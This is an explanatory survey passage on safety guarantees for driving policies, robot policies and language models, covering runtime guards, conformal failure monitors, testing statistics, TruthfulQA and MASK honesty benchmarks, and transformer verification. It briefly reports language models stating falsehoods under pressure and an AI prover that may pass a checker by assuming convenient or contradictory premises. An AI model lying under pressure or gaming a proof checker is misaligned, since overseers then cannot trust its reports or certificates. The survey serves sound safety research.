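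A new policy can also change how other drivers behave. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out that a simulator may accurately predict one policy's accident rate but not the next one's, if the new policy confuses human drivers by doing something odd and the simulator doesn't model their reaction.

### Alarms with a known false-alarm rate

A monitor can check for unusual behaviour during operation, and conformal prediction can set its threshold. Suppose an engineer has 99 normal runs and scores each one for jerkiness. The threshold is the 95th score in ascending order. If a new run comes from the same conditions, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so it exceeds the threshold with 5 per cent probability.

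This argument requires exchangeable runs, meaning that their order carries no information. Nath and colleagues warn that data from feedback-controlled systems often break this condition. Even when it holds, the 5 per cent is only the rate of false alarms on normal runs, so experiments are needed to find out how many failures the monitor will catch.

Gupta (2026), in *How VLAs Fail Differently*, ran such experiments on three types of robot policy in 450 simulated episodes. VQ-BeT chooses from a learned list of movements, Diffusion Policy refines random noise into an action, and ACT produces several actions at a time. VQ-BeT and Diffusion Policy pushed an object to a target, and ACT passed a cube between two robot arms. The table gives the probability that a failed episode scores higher than a successful one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

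| Warning sign | VQ-BeT | Diffusion Policy | ACT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent reversals of direction | 0.93 | 0.79 | 0.91 |
| Jerky movement | 0.88 | 0.41 | 0.69 |
| Exceeding speed limits | 0.69 | 0.41 | 0.52 |

Gupta concludes that no single monitor works for all types of policy. Jerkiness predicted failure well for VQ-BeT but was worse than guessing for Diffusion Policy. Speed checks, which the paper describes as the most common safety mechanism in the software for such robots, were weak or useless for all three policy types. With Diffusion Policy, successful episodes contained larger movements than failed ones, and therefore more speed violations. Reversals are an exception because they had some predictive value for all three, though much less for Diffusion Policy.

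These scores may overstate how useful the monitors would be in operation. Gupta calculated them over whole episodes, so they don't establish that a warning would arrive early enough to prevent a failure. The predictions for ACT are based on only 50 episodes. In an additional test that enforced position and speed limits, success rates fell by 1 to 6 percentage points for all three policies. None of these drops is statistically significant, but the samples are too small to rule out a real loss.

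A robot that moves smoothly towards the wrong object would not trigger any of these alarms. Gupta describes the software as monitoring infrastructure, not a safety guarantee.

### Comparing the guarantees

| Method | What is guaranteed | About which component | Main assumptions | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run-time guard | The car doesn't cause a collision | The guard, with any policy behind it | Correct positions and speeds; reaction and braking limits hold; a fallback exists at the start | Longer gaps; paths about 30% further from the human ones in Geiger and Straehle |
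| Verified tracking network | The robot avoids obstacles and reaches the goal from every state in a region | A small network following one fixed path | Known obstacles, accurate equations, limited disturbances | Only stored paths are available; minutes of computing for each |
| Repeated trials | The failure rate is below a limit, with stated confidence | The whole system | Independent trials; policy and conditions stay the same | No change in driving; about $3/p$ clean trials for a rate $p$ |
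| Surrogate model | The same, with an estimate of where the risk lies | The surrogate by proof, the whole system by sampling | The same, and a realistic simulator | No change in driving; more simulations than counting failures |
| Conformal monitor | A limited rate of false alarms | The alarm threshold | New normal runs resemble the calibration runs | Unnecessary interruptions; some failures go undetected |

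An engineer can combine these methods by using trials to check a guard's assumptions. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues propose this for perception, using at least two independent sensor subsystems that can each detect every object. If a dangerous error requires both to fail in the same hour, each can fail about once in 30,000 hours and dangerous errors will still occur only about once in a billion hours. By the $3/n$ rule, confirming this failure rate for each subsystem takes about 95,000 hours of recordings without a failure, close to their estimate of roughly 100,000. Recordings are enough because the guard's proof already covers the driving decisions.

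The saving depends on the subsystems failing independently. If thick fog blinds the camera and the laser scanner together once in 100,000 hours, the combined failure rate is 10,000 times the target, even though each subsystem fails rarely enough to pass its own test.

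## What does this imply for large models trained on human data?

A large language model, the kind of network behind chatbots, starts out as an imitator of everyone whose writing is in its training data. In the first stage of training, called pretraining, it learns to predict the next token of a text, which is a word or part of a word. The text so far is the observation, and the token the writer chose is the expert's action. Training minimises the log loss,

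$$-\sum_t \log \pi(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1}),$$

so pretraining is a form of behaviour cloning. When the model writes, each token it produces becomes part of the text it reads next, which closes the loop.

The writers also had information that the model lacks. Someone who writes "the train leaves at 9:14" has usually looked at a timetable. A model trained on such sentences can produce a plausible time in the same confident form without access to a timetable, much as a driving policy can copy experts' clear-day speed in fog.

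Vision-language-action models extend this approach to robots. Engineers further train a network pretrained on images and text, using recordings of robot movements, many of them made by people steering the robot. The trained model turns a camera image and an instruction such as "put the cup on the shelf" into motor commands.

The comparison with imitation weakens after pretraining, when developers usually train language models by reinforcement learning, with rewards based on human ratings or on automatic checks, such as whether a program passes its tests. These rewards can favour answers that no writer in the data would have given, so theorems about closeness to the expert no longer apply to the finished model. Human errors can still enter through the ratings, because a rater who believes a myth may reward an answer that repeats it.

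### False answers learned from people

*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) measured how often language models repeat human misconceptions. It used 817 questions, on subjects such as health and law, that some people would answer falsely. The best model tested was truthful on 58 per cent of the questions, compared with 94 per cent for people, and the largest models were generally the least truthful. This is expected of an imitator, since a model that predicts human text better also predicts popular myths better. *TruthfulQA* suggests that training on objectives other than imitation would help more than making models larger.

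Those models are long out of date. Future AGI's *What Is TruthfulQA?*, a glossary entry from a software vendor, describes the multiple-choice versions of the test as essentially saturated by May 2026, meaning that leading models score too well on them to be told apart. Researchers still use the version in which models write their own answers. For example, *CHORD* (2026), a paper on detecting false answers, compares each written answer with lists of accepted answers and known wrong ones.

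Even a perfect score would be limited evidence. By the $3/n$ rule for tests with no failures, 817 correct answers would imply an error rate below about 0.4 per cent, but only for new questions drawn in the same way. The questions have also been public since 2021, so newer models may have trained on them.

A truthful answer isn't necessarily an honest one either. *A benchmark for measuring honesty in AI systems* introduces MASK, a test that separates what a model treats as true from what it states under pressure. Larger models were not necessarily more honest. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) adds that models trained to reason step by step give more structured and persuasive answers, which makes the false ones harder to notice.

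### What would a proof have to cover?

A proof about the car-following example needs a policy, a set of starting states, a model of the world and a specification. For a language model, the policy is the easiest of these to supply. The weights define it exactly once an engineer fixes the method for choosing tokens, and the main obstacle is size. *LLM-Guided Synthesis, Testing, and Verification of Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems* (Zheng, Baruah and Thompson, 2026) reports on a seminar where one speaker said current verifiers can handle about 100 million parameters, mostly in image classifiers. Even OLMo 2 1B, which the speaker proposed as a small and realistic target, has about ten times as many.

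The starting set for a chatbot is every message a user might send. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $10^{94}$ messages of 20 tokens. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues, 2026) points out that a verifier with no access to the model's internals would have to try all of them in the worst case. The car has infinitely many starting states, but a verifier can cover them with a few intervals because gaps and speeds are numbers. Messages have no such natural intervals, and adding the word "not" can reverse a request.

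Verifiers therefore work with embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent tokens inside the network. A verifier can check every point within a small distance of a word's embedding. Most of those points don't correspond to any word, and a synonym's embedding may lie outside that distance.

A requirement that concerns only the text of one answer needs almost no model of the world. But harm usually happens after the answer, and depends on who reads it and what that person does. In proofs about cars, engineers handle this uncertainty by assuming that other drivers might do anything within their physical limits. Nobody can write down comparable limits for a reader. If the model of the world allows the reader to do anything, almost every useful answer fails the check.

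The specification is harder still. In its simplest form, truthfulness over a set of questions $X$ would be

$$\forall x \in X:\; \text{truthful}\big(x, \pi(x)\big).$$

The verifier needs a definition of "truthful" that determines whether any possible answer to any question is truthful. The answer lists in TruthfulQA roughly do this for 817 questions, but a program that did it for all questions would need the correct answer to every one. If the rule were only that the model must never state a falsehood, a model that replies "I don't know" to everything would pass, like the car that never moves.

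"Harmless" also depends on context, because the same paragraph about a poison could help a doctor or a murderer. An engineer could learn a definition from human judgements, but by the circularity argument that definition would permit whatever the judges habitually get wrong.

Zheng and colleagues report that seminar participants repeatedly identified the specification as a bottleneck and called full verification of general-purpose models a "grand challenge". They recommended starting with tasks whose results a separate program can check, such as translating code, and with guardrail models, small networks that screen for unsafe content. A proof might show that no small change to a particular message alters the guardrail's classification of it, but it would not show that the original classification was right.

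### What has been proved about transformers?

Nearly all large language models are transformers, which are built around an operation called attention. Each token produces a query $q$, a key $k$ and a value $v$, all of them lists of numbers. An attention head combines the values into a weighted average,

$$y = \sum_j a_j v_j, \qquad a_j = \frac{e^{q \cdot k_j}}{\sum_l e^{q \cdot k_l}},$$

which gives more weight to tokens whose keys match the query (leaving out a scaling factor).

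The product of query and key is hard for a verifier to handle because both can change with the input. Suppose each is a single number between 0 and 1. Then $qk$ is at most $q$ and at most $k$, so either is a sound upper bound. At $q = 0.9$ and $k = 0.2$, the product is 0.18, so $k$ is the tighter bound, but $q$ is tighter if the values are swapped. In *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026) combine the two bounds into $(1-\alpha)q + \alpha k$, which is sound for any $\alpha$ from 0 to 1, and search for the values of $\alpha$ that give the tightest final result.

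They tested this on ten small networks that classify reviews as positive or negative, none with more than six layers. They required the classification to stay the same when the embedding of one word moves by up to $\varepsilon$. For six-layer networks, the new method certified values of $\varepsilon$ up to 3.6 times as large as an earlier method did, but it took an average of 11 to 16 minutes per problem, compared with about 10 seconds for the earlier method. Liu and colleagues describe the verification of transformers as still "at a very early stage".

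In *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention*, Ataei (2026) proved that even a single attention head can be hard to verify. Finding the largest possible output in a given direction is NP-hard with only two tokens if the query can vary and each number in the embeddings has its own range. The problem becomes tractable if the query is fixed, or if each token can only be replaced by tokens from a list. Ataei also computed bounds for every head of GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019. These bounds were typically 4 to 20 times tighter than those from standard linear methods. They limit how far one head's output can move, but they don't establish anything about the text the whole model writes.

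Agarwal and colleagues try to replace the transformer with a weighted automaton, a set of states joined by arrows with numbers on them, which is easier to check. They first rewrite a one-layer transformer as a network that reads one token at a time, although this network needs the last token's query before it starts. They then approximate this network using a table with a row and a column for every string up to a chosen length. With 50,000 tokens and strings of at most two, the table has about 2.5 billion rows and as many columns.

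*Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that most defences for language models, including reinforcement learning from human ratings, have no provable guarantees. But it predicts that verifiers will eventually be able to prove individual properties of models with billions of parameters.

### Shorter proofs from understanding a network

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out which algorithm a network's weights implement. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) uses it to shorten proofs about a network's accuracy. The researchers trained 151 one-layer transformers to find the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. A computer can try all of the roughly 16.8 million possible inputs, but the researchers wanted to know how much of that work they could avoid by explaining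 how the network finds its answer.

The networks solve the task by paying the most attention to the largest number and copying it. Attention rises by a factor of about 3.4 each time a number increases by one. Because attention takes an average, the researchers could prove that a network handles a complicated input correctly if it handles certain simpler ones. For example, to prove that a network handles 7, 20, 50, 12 correctly, they can check inputs made up of 50, 12 and either 7 or 20, covering both cases. The shorter proofs also group small numbers together and approximate parts of the network.

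| Method of proof | Arithmetic operations | Proved accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | $2^{47}$, about 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Check only the simpler inputs | $2^{25}$, about 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also group small numbers | $2^{21}$, about 2 million | 70.2% |
| Group them, with a cruder way of adding bounds | $2^{21}$ | 34.9% |
| Approximate parts of the network, with crude error bounds | $2^{21}$ | 0.0003% |

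The networks are the same in every row, so the lower figures come from the proofs, not worse performance. The proofs also guarantee only average accuracy. A bound of 95.3 per cent leaves nearly 800,000 inputs on which the network might be wrong, and an attacker could choose one of them.

Later work uses such proofs to test explanations. In *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), an explanation is better if it leads to a tighter bound with less computation. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) compares two explanations of networks that combine elements of a mathematical group, as in adding hours on a clock. In one example, the proof based on the better explanation guaranteed 100 per cent accuracy, while the proof based on the other guaranteed only 0 per cent.

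A person had to write each of these proofs for a particular kind of network. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) outlines a way to automate the process using a crosscoder, an extra network that describes the activity in many layers with one shared list of features. Its description is slightly wrong at every layer, and the proof has to account for how the errors build up. If $K_l$ is the most that layer $l$ can magnify an existing error and $\delta_l$ is the new error it adds, then

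$$\varepsilon_l \leq K_l\,\varepsilon_{l-1} + \delta_l.$$

With $K_l = 2$ and $\delta_l = 0.01$, the bound after ten layers is about 10, a thousand times the error any one layer adds. In experiments on a 33-million-parameter model that writes children's stories, the method gave useful bounds within a single layer of one type, but not for the whole model. Gross and colleagues ran into the same problem in their much smaller networks. They knew of no short argument for why the actual errors stayed small, and they suspect that in many cases none exists.

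### Robot errors that more data cannot remove

Manganaris and colleagues observe that as robot policies grow more complex, they become more capable but also harder to be confident in. *Action Hallucination in Generative Vision-Language-Action Models* (Soh and Lim, 2026) finds that some errors are unavoidable in one common design, policies that turn random noise into an action, as diffusion policies do.

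Suppose a robot has to pass at least 1 metre to the left or right of an obstacle's centre. A diffusion policy can use its input noise to choose a side instead of averaging the two routes, but its action changes continuously with the noise. If some noise values lead left and others lead right, some values in between lead into the obstacle. Soh and Lim prove that the policy then has a nonzero probability of producing an invalid action, however large the network or its training set.

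They also give a lower limit on that probability. In this example, let the noise $z$ follow a standard normal distribution, and let the robot's sideways position change by at most $L$ metres per unit of noise. If the policy chooses each side equally often, the limit is

$$P(\text{invalid action}) \;\geq\; P\big(|z| < 1/L\big).$$

This is 8 per cent for $L = 10$ and 0.8 per cent for $L = 100$. A proof that the robot is safe for every noise value must therefore fail. The policy could avoid the problem by always passing on the same side, or a separate component could choose the side before the policy generates the movement. The theorem doesn't apply to models that output actions as discrete tokens.

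Contact tasks require precision in several directions at once. If inserting a peg requires accuracy in two directions, reducing the tolerance from 1 millimetre to 0.1 means the policy must concentrate its actions 100 times more densely around the target. Diffusion policies can do this by refining an action over many small steps, and the number of steps required grows only logarithmically with the precision.

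Small risks add up over long tasks. If a robot has at most a 99 per cent chance of making progress at each of 200 required steps, it completes the task at most about 13 per cent of the time. Generating many complete plans and checking them may not help. If one plan in a million is valid and the checker wrongly accepts one bad plan in a thousand, about a thousand bad plans pass for every good one. Soh and Lim recommend checking partial plans and using the results to guide the search.

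*Position* (Chen, Manchester and Chen, 2026) questions what successful trials show about these robots. Its full title states that such models "Cannot Be Verified to Perform Physical Reasoning", where "verified" means established by testing, not proved. A robot that lifts a cup may have adapted its grip to the cup's weight, or it may only have recognised a familiar scene. A success rate doesn't distinguish between the two. The paper cites a model that had near-perfect scores on tabletop tasks but did much worse when irrelevant objects were added.

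They propose tests that change one factor at a time, for example by giving the robot two cups that look identical but differ in weight. They also argue that pretraining on images and text can't, even in principle, teach a model about properties such as mass and friction. This goes too far, because a caption can state that a ball is made of lead, but the criticism of success rates doesn't depend on that claim. A formal proof could also fail to show how the robot succeeds, but the proof's model of the world would have to cover every weight and surface the robot might encounter.

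### The dispute over guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues argue that developers should pursue guarantees even for advanced AI. Critical infrastructure already has to meet high safety standards. In their view, AI systems may soon be at least as critical, so their standards should be at least as strict, and above some level of risk developers should have to provide evidence of safety. Dalrymple and colleagues argue that their approach, "guaranteed safe AI", could plausibly supply this evidence while keeping AI systems competitive.

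There is a strong case for high standards, but they don't necessarily require proofs. The car industry's safety standard, ISO 26262, relies on hazard analysis, safety goals and testing, and doesn't require proof that a car will never crash. A defender of guarantees can reply that engineers understand how brakes fail much better than how a large network fails, so testing alone is weaker evidence for the network.

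Critics also doubt that anyone can write an adequate model of the world. In a 2024 post on the limits of formal verification, Andrew Dickson objects that physics, chemistry and biology have no complete set of symbolic rules, and that nobody can measure starting conditions accurately enough for strong guarantees. But a proof may not need a complete model. The highway proof by Prebet and colleagues uses limits on braking and acceleration without describing tyres or engines. This approach works for a car in a lane but not yet for a chatbot, because nobody has found similar limits on what a reader might do.

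Broad requirements are also hard to specify. Even for vehicles, the seminar participants considered "avoid collisions" far too weak a specification. An engineer can still state many narrow requirements precisely, for example that a software agent must never delete a file outside its own folder. A run-time guard can enforce that rule without any proof about the agent's network.

Current verifiers can't handle the largest models, but it may be enough to verify what those models produce. A large model could propose a program or plan with a proof that the program or plan is safe, and a small checker could accept or reject the proof regardless of the model's size. Zheng and colleagues distinguish AI that produces such certificates from AI that is itself certified, and list producing certificates for restricted problems as a useful task for language models. The approach is therefore much more credible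 for narrow tasks with checkable results than for a general assistant.

### Do AI-written proofs change the picture?

AI systems now write machine-checked proofs of research-level theorems. This matters for verification because proofs and certificates, such as barrier functions, are often hard to find but easy to check. At the seminar, Taylor Johnson of Vanderbilt University argued that AI agents are very productive wherever something can check their work. Vibecheck, a network verifier that two researchers wrote with a programming agent, is an early example. AI could also look for the explanations that compact proofs need, which people have had to find by hand so far.

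But better search can't shorten every proof. Deciding whether a ReLU network can violate a safety property is NP-complete. If every safe network had a short proof of its safety, NP would equal co-NP, which most experts believe is false. So some true safety properties probably have no short proof for any AI to find. The networks engineers use in practice may be easier to verify, especially if engineers choose designs with verification in mind.

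A proof checker also doesn't check whether the theorem is the one the engineer wanted. To prove that a car never hits the car ahead, an AI system might assume that the car ahead never brakes hard. If the assumptions contradict each other, the system can prove anything. Weaker statements are easier to prove, so a search for any proof that the checker accepts may favour them.

Zheng and colleagues consider language models useful for translating requirements into logic, but warn against mistaking this help for formal soundness. Someone still has to check that the translation matches what people want and that the assumptions hold in the real world. In the car-following example, an engineer can read the theorem in a few minutes and measure the braking limits on a test track. Nobody has yet written a comparable formal statement of what it means for an AI system to be "harmless".
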